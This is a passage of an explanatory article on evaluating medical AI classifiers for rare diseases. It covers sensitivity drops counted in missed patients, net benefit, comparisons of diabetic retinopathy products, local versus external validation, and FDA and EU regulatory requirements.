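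Sensitivity can therefore appear to change with prevalence even if the model and the quality of the labels stay the same. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* makes this point about imperfect labels in general. For example, suppose both hospitals correctly label 99.9% of patients without the cancer, but 5% of patients have it at the development hospital and 1% at the new one. The skin model's sensitivity would appear to fall from 0.79 to 0.74. Adding patients would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

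These examples assume that the model's errors are independent of errors in the labels, which may not hold if the same program also labeled the model's training data.

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives formulas that correct for label errors when their rate is known. For a rare disease, the rate has to be known very accurately. If the labels miss no cancers, Sherwin's formula estimates that 45 of the 50 labelled positives are real when the labels' specificity is 99.9%, but that none are when it is 99.0%.

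Having specialists recheck the positives is safer, and with only 50 it is quick. They should recheck all 50 without knowing the model's answers. If they rechecked only the 12 that the model missed, they could remove misses but no correct detections, so its sensitivity could only go up.

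## What does a small drop in a rare class imply for a claim that a model is ready for use?

Suppose the hospital rechecks its labels, collects far more cases, and confirms that the skin model's sensitivity for the rare cancer has fallen from 0.80 to 0.76. Whether the model is still fit for use depends on what happens to the patients it now misses, and on what the hospital would do without it.

### The drop counted in patients

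Among 100,000 people of whom 1% have the cancer, the model would miss 200 of the 1,000 cases at its old sensitivity and 240 at the new one, an increase of 20%. If specificity stays at 0.90, accuracy falls only from 89.90% to 89.86%, because it depends mostly on the 99,000 people without the cancer. The negative predictive value, which is the share of people with a negative result who don't have the cancer, falls from 99.78% to 99.73%.

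The same change can be reported as a 0.04-percentage-point drop in accuracy or a 20% rise in missed cases, so a developer can make it look small and a critic can make it look large. The relative figure can also mislead. If sensitivity fell from 0.980 to 0.976, missed cases would still rise by 20%, but only from 20 to 24. The number of extra missed patients, 40 per 100,000 for the original drop, is the easiest figure to weigh against other consequences.

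With only the first 50 cases at each hospital, the 95% interval for that number would have run from 120 fewer missed cases to 200 more.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

The harm from 40 missed cancers depends on the disease. If the tumour grows slowly and patients return for another check within a year, doctors will probably find most of the 40 in time. If it spreads within months, some patients will die because of the delay. False alarms do harm too, since each may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

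Net benefit, as before, weighs these errors against each other. In terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, it is:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the lowest risk at which the hospital would order a biopsy. The table gives the skin model's net benefit per 100,000 people, with specificity fixed at 0.90.

| False alarms accepted per cancer found | t | Net benefit at sensitivity 0.80 | Net benefit at sensitivity 0.76 |
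|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 700 | 660 |
| 19 | 5% | 279 | 239 |
| 9 | 10% | −300 | −340 |

The drop lowers net benefit by 40 in every row. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a hospital that accepts 19 or 99 false alarms should prefer the model to no model both before and after the drop. A hospital that accepts only nine should reject the model in both cases. The drop reverses the decision only for a hospital that would accept between 12.4 and 13.0 false alarms.

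A small drop matters more when the alternative is nearly as good as the model. If the hospital's doctors on their own have a sensitivity of 0.78 and the same specificity as the model, the model finds 20 more cancers than they do per 100,000 people before the drop and 20 fewer after the drop.

A small drop in specificity can do more harm than the four-point drop in sensitivity. If specificity falls by one point, from 0.90 to 0.89, the model raises 990 more false alarms. For a hospital that accepts 19 false alarms per cancer found, these are as bad as 52 missed cancers, more than the 40 missed because of the drop in sensitivity. They are only as bad as 10 missed cancers for a hospital that accepts 99 false alarms per cancer found.

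The right value of t differs between diseases, so a model that covers ten diseases needs ten calculations. One extra percentage point of sensitivity for a harmless condition that affects 10% of patients would find 100 more cases per 100,000 patients. Overall accuracy would rise despite the 40 missed cancers, but few patients would accept this trade.

### Whether a doctor also reads the case

There would be 40 extra misses if nobody rechecked the patients the model clears. The next table shows how many of 1,000 cancers would be missed if a doctor who finds 85% of these cancers also checked those patients, and the doctor's errors were independent of the model's.

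| Arrangement | Missed at 0.80 | Missed at 0.76 | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | 200 | 240 | 40 |
| The doctor reads only the cases that the model flags | 320 | 354 | 34 |
| The doctor reads every case, and either can raise the alarm | 30 | 36 | 6 |

A doctor who reads only the flagged cases removes false alarms but can't recover a cancer the model cleared. Having the doctor read every case protects patients well if the doctor's errors are independent of the model's. If the 40 newly missed cancers are faint ones that the doctor misses too, all 40 go undiagnosed. The doctor may also look less carefully once the model has cleared a patient. If the doctor examined only half of the cleared patients properly, the extra misses would rise from 6 to 23.

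The claim that a doctor will check the model's output therefore needs its own evidence. The hospital can test it by having doctors read the same cases with and without the model and counting the cancers that both the doctor and the model miss.

### What each claim needs

Collins and colleagues warn that calling a model "validated" suggests it has reached some agreed standard, and that people may wrongly take this as approval for clinical use. Claims such as "generalises", "robust across sites" and "safe for deployment" carry the same risk, and each needs evidence for every disease it covers.

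A claim that a model generalises has little meaning until the developer says where it generalises to. A test at a public hospital in one country can support a claim about similar hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that even if the model does well there on both familiar and unfamiliar patients, the result gives no information about patients who differ even more. The developer needs a frozen model and, for each disease, confirmed cases from the intended kind of hospital and an interval for the loss that lies below a margin chosen in advance. If the external data contained only eight of the model's ten diseases, the claim can cover only those eight.

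Some studies use a much weaker criterion and call a model validated if the confidence interval for its external AUROC includes the original value. Van Calster and colleagues see no scientific basis for this practice. If the same criterion were applied to sensitivity, developers could pass more easily by testing fewer rare cases. The skin model found 38 of 50 cases, which gives an interval of 0.63 to 0.86. That includes the original 0.80, so the model would pass. It would also pass if it found only three of five cases, because the interval would then be 0.23 to 0.88.

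A claim that a model is "robust across sites" is about the spread of results between hospitals, so an average can't support it. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, which other researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths had a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89, so at a new hospital the model might predict anywhere from about half to about four times the actual number of deaths.

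The kind of hospital used for validation matters, as well as the number of hospitals. In a study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries, AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

For a rare disease, variation in a model's sensitivity between hospitals is hard to measure, even with many hospitals. If each contributes five cases and the true sensitivity is 0.80 everywhere, chance alone gives the measured sensitivities a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. A real variation of five points would be almost impossible to detect. With 50 cases per hospital, the standard deviation from chance falls to about six points.

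A claim that a model is "safe for deployment" needs evidence about the whole system in which it will be used, including the threshold, the doctors and what happens after an alarm. For each disease, the developer should be able to say how many cases the hospital would miss with the model and how many it misses now. A trial such as MASAI, which counted the cancers that screening had missed, comes much closer to providing these numbers than a test on stored images. Few rare diseases will ever have a large enough trial. A hospital can still use the model for common diseases, as long as a doctor continues to look for the rare ones in patients the model clears.

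Developers can often avoid the problem by describing the result instead of labeling it. The table gives suggested wording for the skin model, which hospital A built and hospital B tested.

| Result for the rare cancer | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 0.80 at A and 0.76 at B, with 1,680 cases at each | "Sensitivity was 4 points lower at B (95% interval 1 to 7), or about 40 more missed cases per 1,000." |
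| 40 of 50 found at A, 38 of 50 at B | "The change could be anything from a gain of 12 points to a loss of 20. We can't tell whether the model does as well at B." |
| All three cases at B found | "The model found all three cases. Its true sensitivity at B could be as low as 0.44." |
| No cases at B | "We don't know how well the model detects this cancer at B. Do not use a negative result to rule it out." |

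Even the first of these, with its narrow interval, doesn't justify calling the model "safe". It lets the hospital decide whether 40 more missed cases are acceptable for its planned use of the model.

### Marketed systems tested on the same patients

Independent researchers have compared several companies' programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on the same photographs. These comparisons show how well claims that a model is ready for use match its performance in practice. The most important rare class is proliferative retinopathy, the most severe stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow and can cause blindness.

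In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) reported the first large comparison of deep-learning products. They invited 23 companies, and five supplied a total of seven programs, all of which were in clinical use or had regulatory approval somewhere. The programs read 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, and had to refer anyone with any degree of retinopathy or with unreadable images. Measured against the original human grades, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%.

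Specialists then regraded images from 735 visits. On this smaller set, the program labelled A had a specificity of 90.0% and was the only program to exceed the human graders' 84.4%. But it found only 74.4% of the proliferative cases, while the human graders found them all. The percentage and the published p-value together imply that it missed 11 of 43 cases. The Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.60 to 0.85, so 43 cases were enough to reveal a serious weakness but would have been too few to reveal a four-point drop.

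The published 95% intervals for overall sensitivity and specificity are too narrow. Their half-widths match one standard error calculated from all 735 visits, but they should be 1.96 standard errors, calculated from patients with retinopathy for sensitivity and from those without it for specificity. The study also withheld the companies' names, so a hospital couldn't tell whether it was about to buy program A.

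In a newer study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) tested eight European-approved systems, identified by name, on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. They chose that number to measure sensitivity for proliferative retinopathy, the rarest class, with similar precision in the three main ethnic groups. The systems flagged between 95.8% and 99.5% of the 1,978 visits with proliferative disease. The first human graders to read the images referred 95.8% of those visits.

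A system's overall sensitivity was a poor guide to its sensitivity for proliferative disease. Retmarker had the lowest sensitivity for all disease that needed referral, 83.7%, but flagged 97.7% of proliferative cases. OphtAI had a higher overall sensitivity, 89.8%, but the lowest for proliferative cases, 95.8%, and missed about 83 of them, compared with about 45 for Retmarker. High sensitivity could also come with many false positives. NEC's system flagged 99.5% of proliferative cases, but also 61% of people with no visible retinopathy.

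Rudnicka and colleagues also examined how serious the misses were. Among 18,887 cases that needed referral in people who still had good eyesight, each system missed only 5 to 24 that human graders had referred urgently.

The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports the most recent comparison, in which researchers ran four marketed systems on 2,068 photographs from 689 people in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. Of these people, 93 had proliferative retinopathy. Three systems detected all 93 and the fourth, SELENA+, missed one. Detecting all 93 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 0.96, so the single miss doesn't show that SELENA+ is worse.

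Three of the systems took part in both studies. The next table compares them on all disease that needed referral, with images that human graders couldn't read counted as needing referral.

| System | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, London | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Remidio (Medios AI) | 80.3% | 93.7% | 80.9% | 70.3% |
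| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.8% |

Of the three products, OphtAI had the highest sensitivity and lowest specificity in London, but the lowest sensitivity and highest specificity in Tanzania. A hospital in Kilimanjaro that used the London results to choose the most sensitive product would have chosen the one that was least sensitive in Tanzania. The software versions, thresholds and cameras may have differed between the studies. Case mix could explain some of the higher sensitivities in Tanzania, where proliferative disease made up 25% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 8% in London.

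A claim that a model is ready for use also depends on whether unreadable images are counted. *From validation to public health impact*, an October 2026 article, cites a review of 34 real-world studies in which pooled sensitivity was 94% for gradable images only. In London, MONA's sensitivity was 84.2% without the unreadable images and 75.2% with them.

All three comparisons may overstate how well products on the market perform, because companies could decline to take part. Only five of the 23 invited companies completed the American study, and eight of 25 took part in the London study.

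### Testing elsewhere or testing at home

When results change this much between sites, a hospital may not be able to rely on outside tests. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that recurring local validation should replace external validation. A hospital would first test the model on its own past records. It would then run the model in "silent mode", recording the answers without acting on them, and compare them with doctors' diagnoses. After adjusting the model to local data, the hospital would put it into use and repeat the tests regularly.

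Youssef and colleagues give several reasons. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. An AUROC doesn't show whether a model improves decisions. Companies also sell the same model to very different hospitals, and a few test sites can't represent them all. If a model predicted hospital readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would be suspicious, because patients and care differ so much between these cities.

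Their main example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the medical-records company Epic. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64, and Epic announced that it would adapt the next version to each hospital. The example supports local testing but also shows the value of external validation, since tests at other hospitals exposed the problem.

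Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever validated once and for all, because patients, measurements and medical practice vary between places and change over time. They also recommend a local study before use and monitoring afterwards. But they differ in wanting more external validation, at many hospitals, so that researchers can measure how much performance varies.

One of their examples, EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, shows why a single test of either kind goes out of date. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Over the same period, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed this growing overestimate, which it would have seen by comparing predicted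 with observed deaths each year.

Repeated local testing works well for a problem like that, because every operation adds information about average risk, but it works much less well for a rare disease. A hospital that examines 20,000 patients a year would see 200 cases of a cancer with 1% prevalence, so it would need more than eight years to collect the 1,680 cases in the wording table. By then its scanners and patients would have changed. If it compared each quarter's 50 cases with a known sensitivity of 0.80, sensitivity would have to fall to about 0.63 before the hospital had an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

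Silent mode also overstates a model's sensitivity when the doctor and the model both miss a cancer, because nobody records the case. Van Calster and colleagues describe a further problem with models that predict future events. Once such a model is in use, a high predicted risk can lead doctors to treat a patient successfully, so the event never happens and the prediction looks wrong.

When each hospital retrains its own copy of the model, the rare cases from one hospital also become weaker evidence about the copy at another, because the copies now differ. Changing only the thresholds or recalibrating the outputs avoids most of this problem, because the model still ranks patients the same way.

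Local data are therefore the better guide to calibration, false alarms and common diseases. For a rare disease, a hospital has to rely mostly on cases pooled from similar hospitals, and can use its own few cases to detect a collapse in performance. Youssef and colleagues would object that nobody has a validated way to measure whether two hospitals are alike, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. This is a good reason to test locally as well, but the hospital would still have too few cases of the rare disease to rely on that test alone.

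### What guidelines and regulators require

As of December 2026, the main guidelines and laws call more clearly for evidence about subgroups than for evidence about each disease. Under the TRIPOD+AI checklist, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and if they examined variation between hospitals, they should report that too. The checklist's example of a subgroup is sociodemographic, so a paper could satisfy that item and still give only an average over diseases. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge a study's quality, its risk of bias and whether it applies to their own question. Neither sets a minimum performance or a maximum acceptable drop.

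In the United States, binding rules for some kinds of radiology software are more specific. For programs that help diagnose cancer, federal regulations in the eCFR require a test set with "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts", including groups defined by other illnesses or by how the images were made. The developer must be able to give performance estimates and confidence intervals for each group, for the intended patients and equipment. The rule for software that prioritises urgent scans, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires a summary of results by factors such as disease stage, lesion type and equipment.

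In 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a similar rule for software that takes measurements from scans, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*. The eCFR text requires the test data to be independent of the data used in training and development. Read literally, this might allow data from held-out patients at the hospital that supplied the development data, but such data would be poor evidence if the software were intended for more varied patients and equipment.

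These provisions require developers to describe the uncertainty for important groups but set no limit on it. If a rare cancer counts as an important group, a developer with 50 cases could report a wide interval and leave the regulator to decide whether that is enough.

The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still a draft, and its recommendations will not be binding even in the final version. It covers the whole life of an AI device and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising the draft a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

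The FDA's final guidance on updating models, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a developer describes future changes in advance. A company that wanted to retrain its model for each hospital, as Youssef and colleagues suggest, would probably need such a plan.

In the European Union, medical devices must already meet the Medical Device Regulation, and most that use AI will also have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 10 of the Act requires test data that are sufficiently representative and take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. These articles don't plainly require a separate result for each diagnosis, because a group of people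 is not the same as a disease.

Those duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postpones the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Omnibus also gives hospitals and other users of high-risk systems a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital could use such data to check whether missed cases are concentrated in one group of patients.

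The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission can limit duties in the AI Act that duplicate those in device law, and in December 2025 it proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI. Until the high-risk rules apply, a European hospital that wants the number of cases and the confidence interval for each disease may have to make reporting them a condition of purchase.
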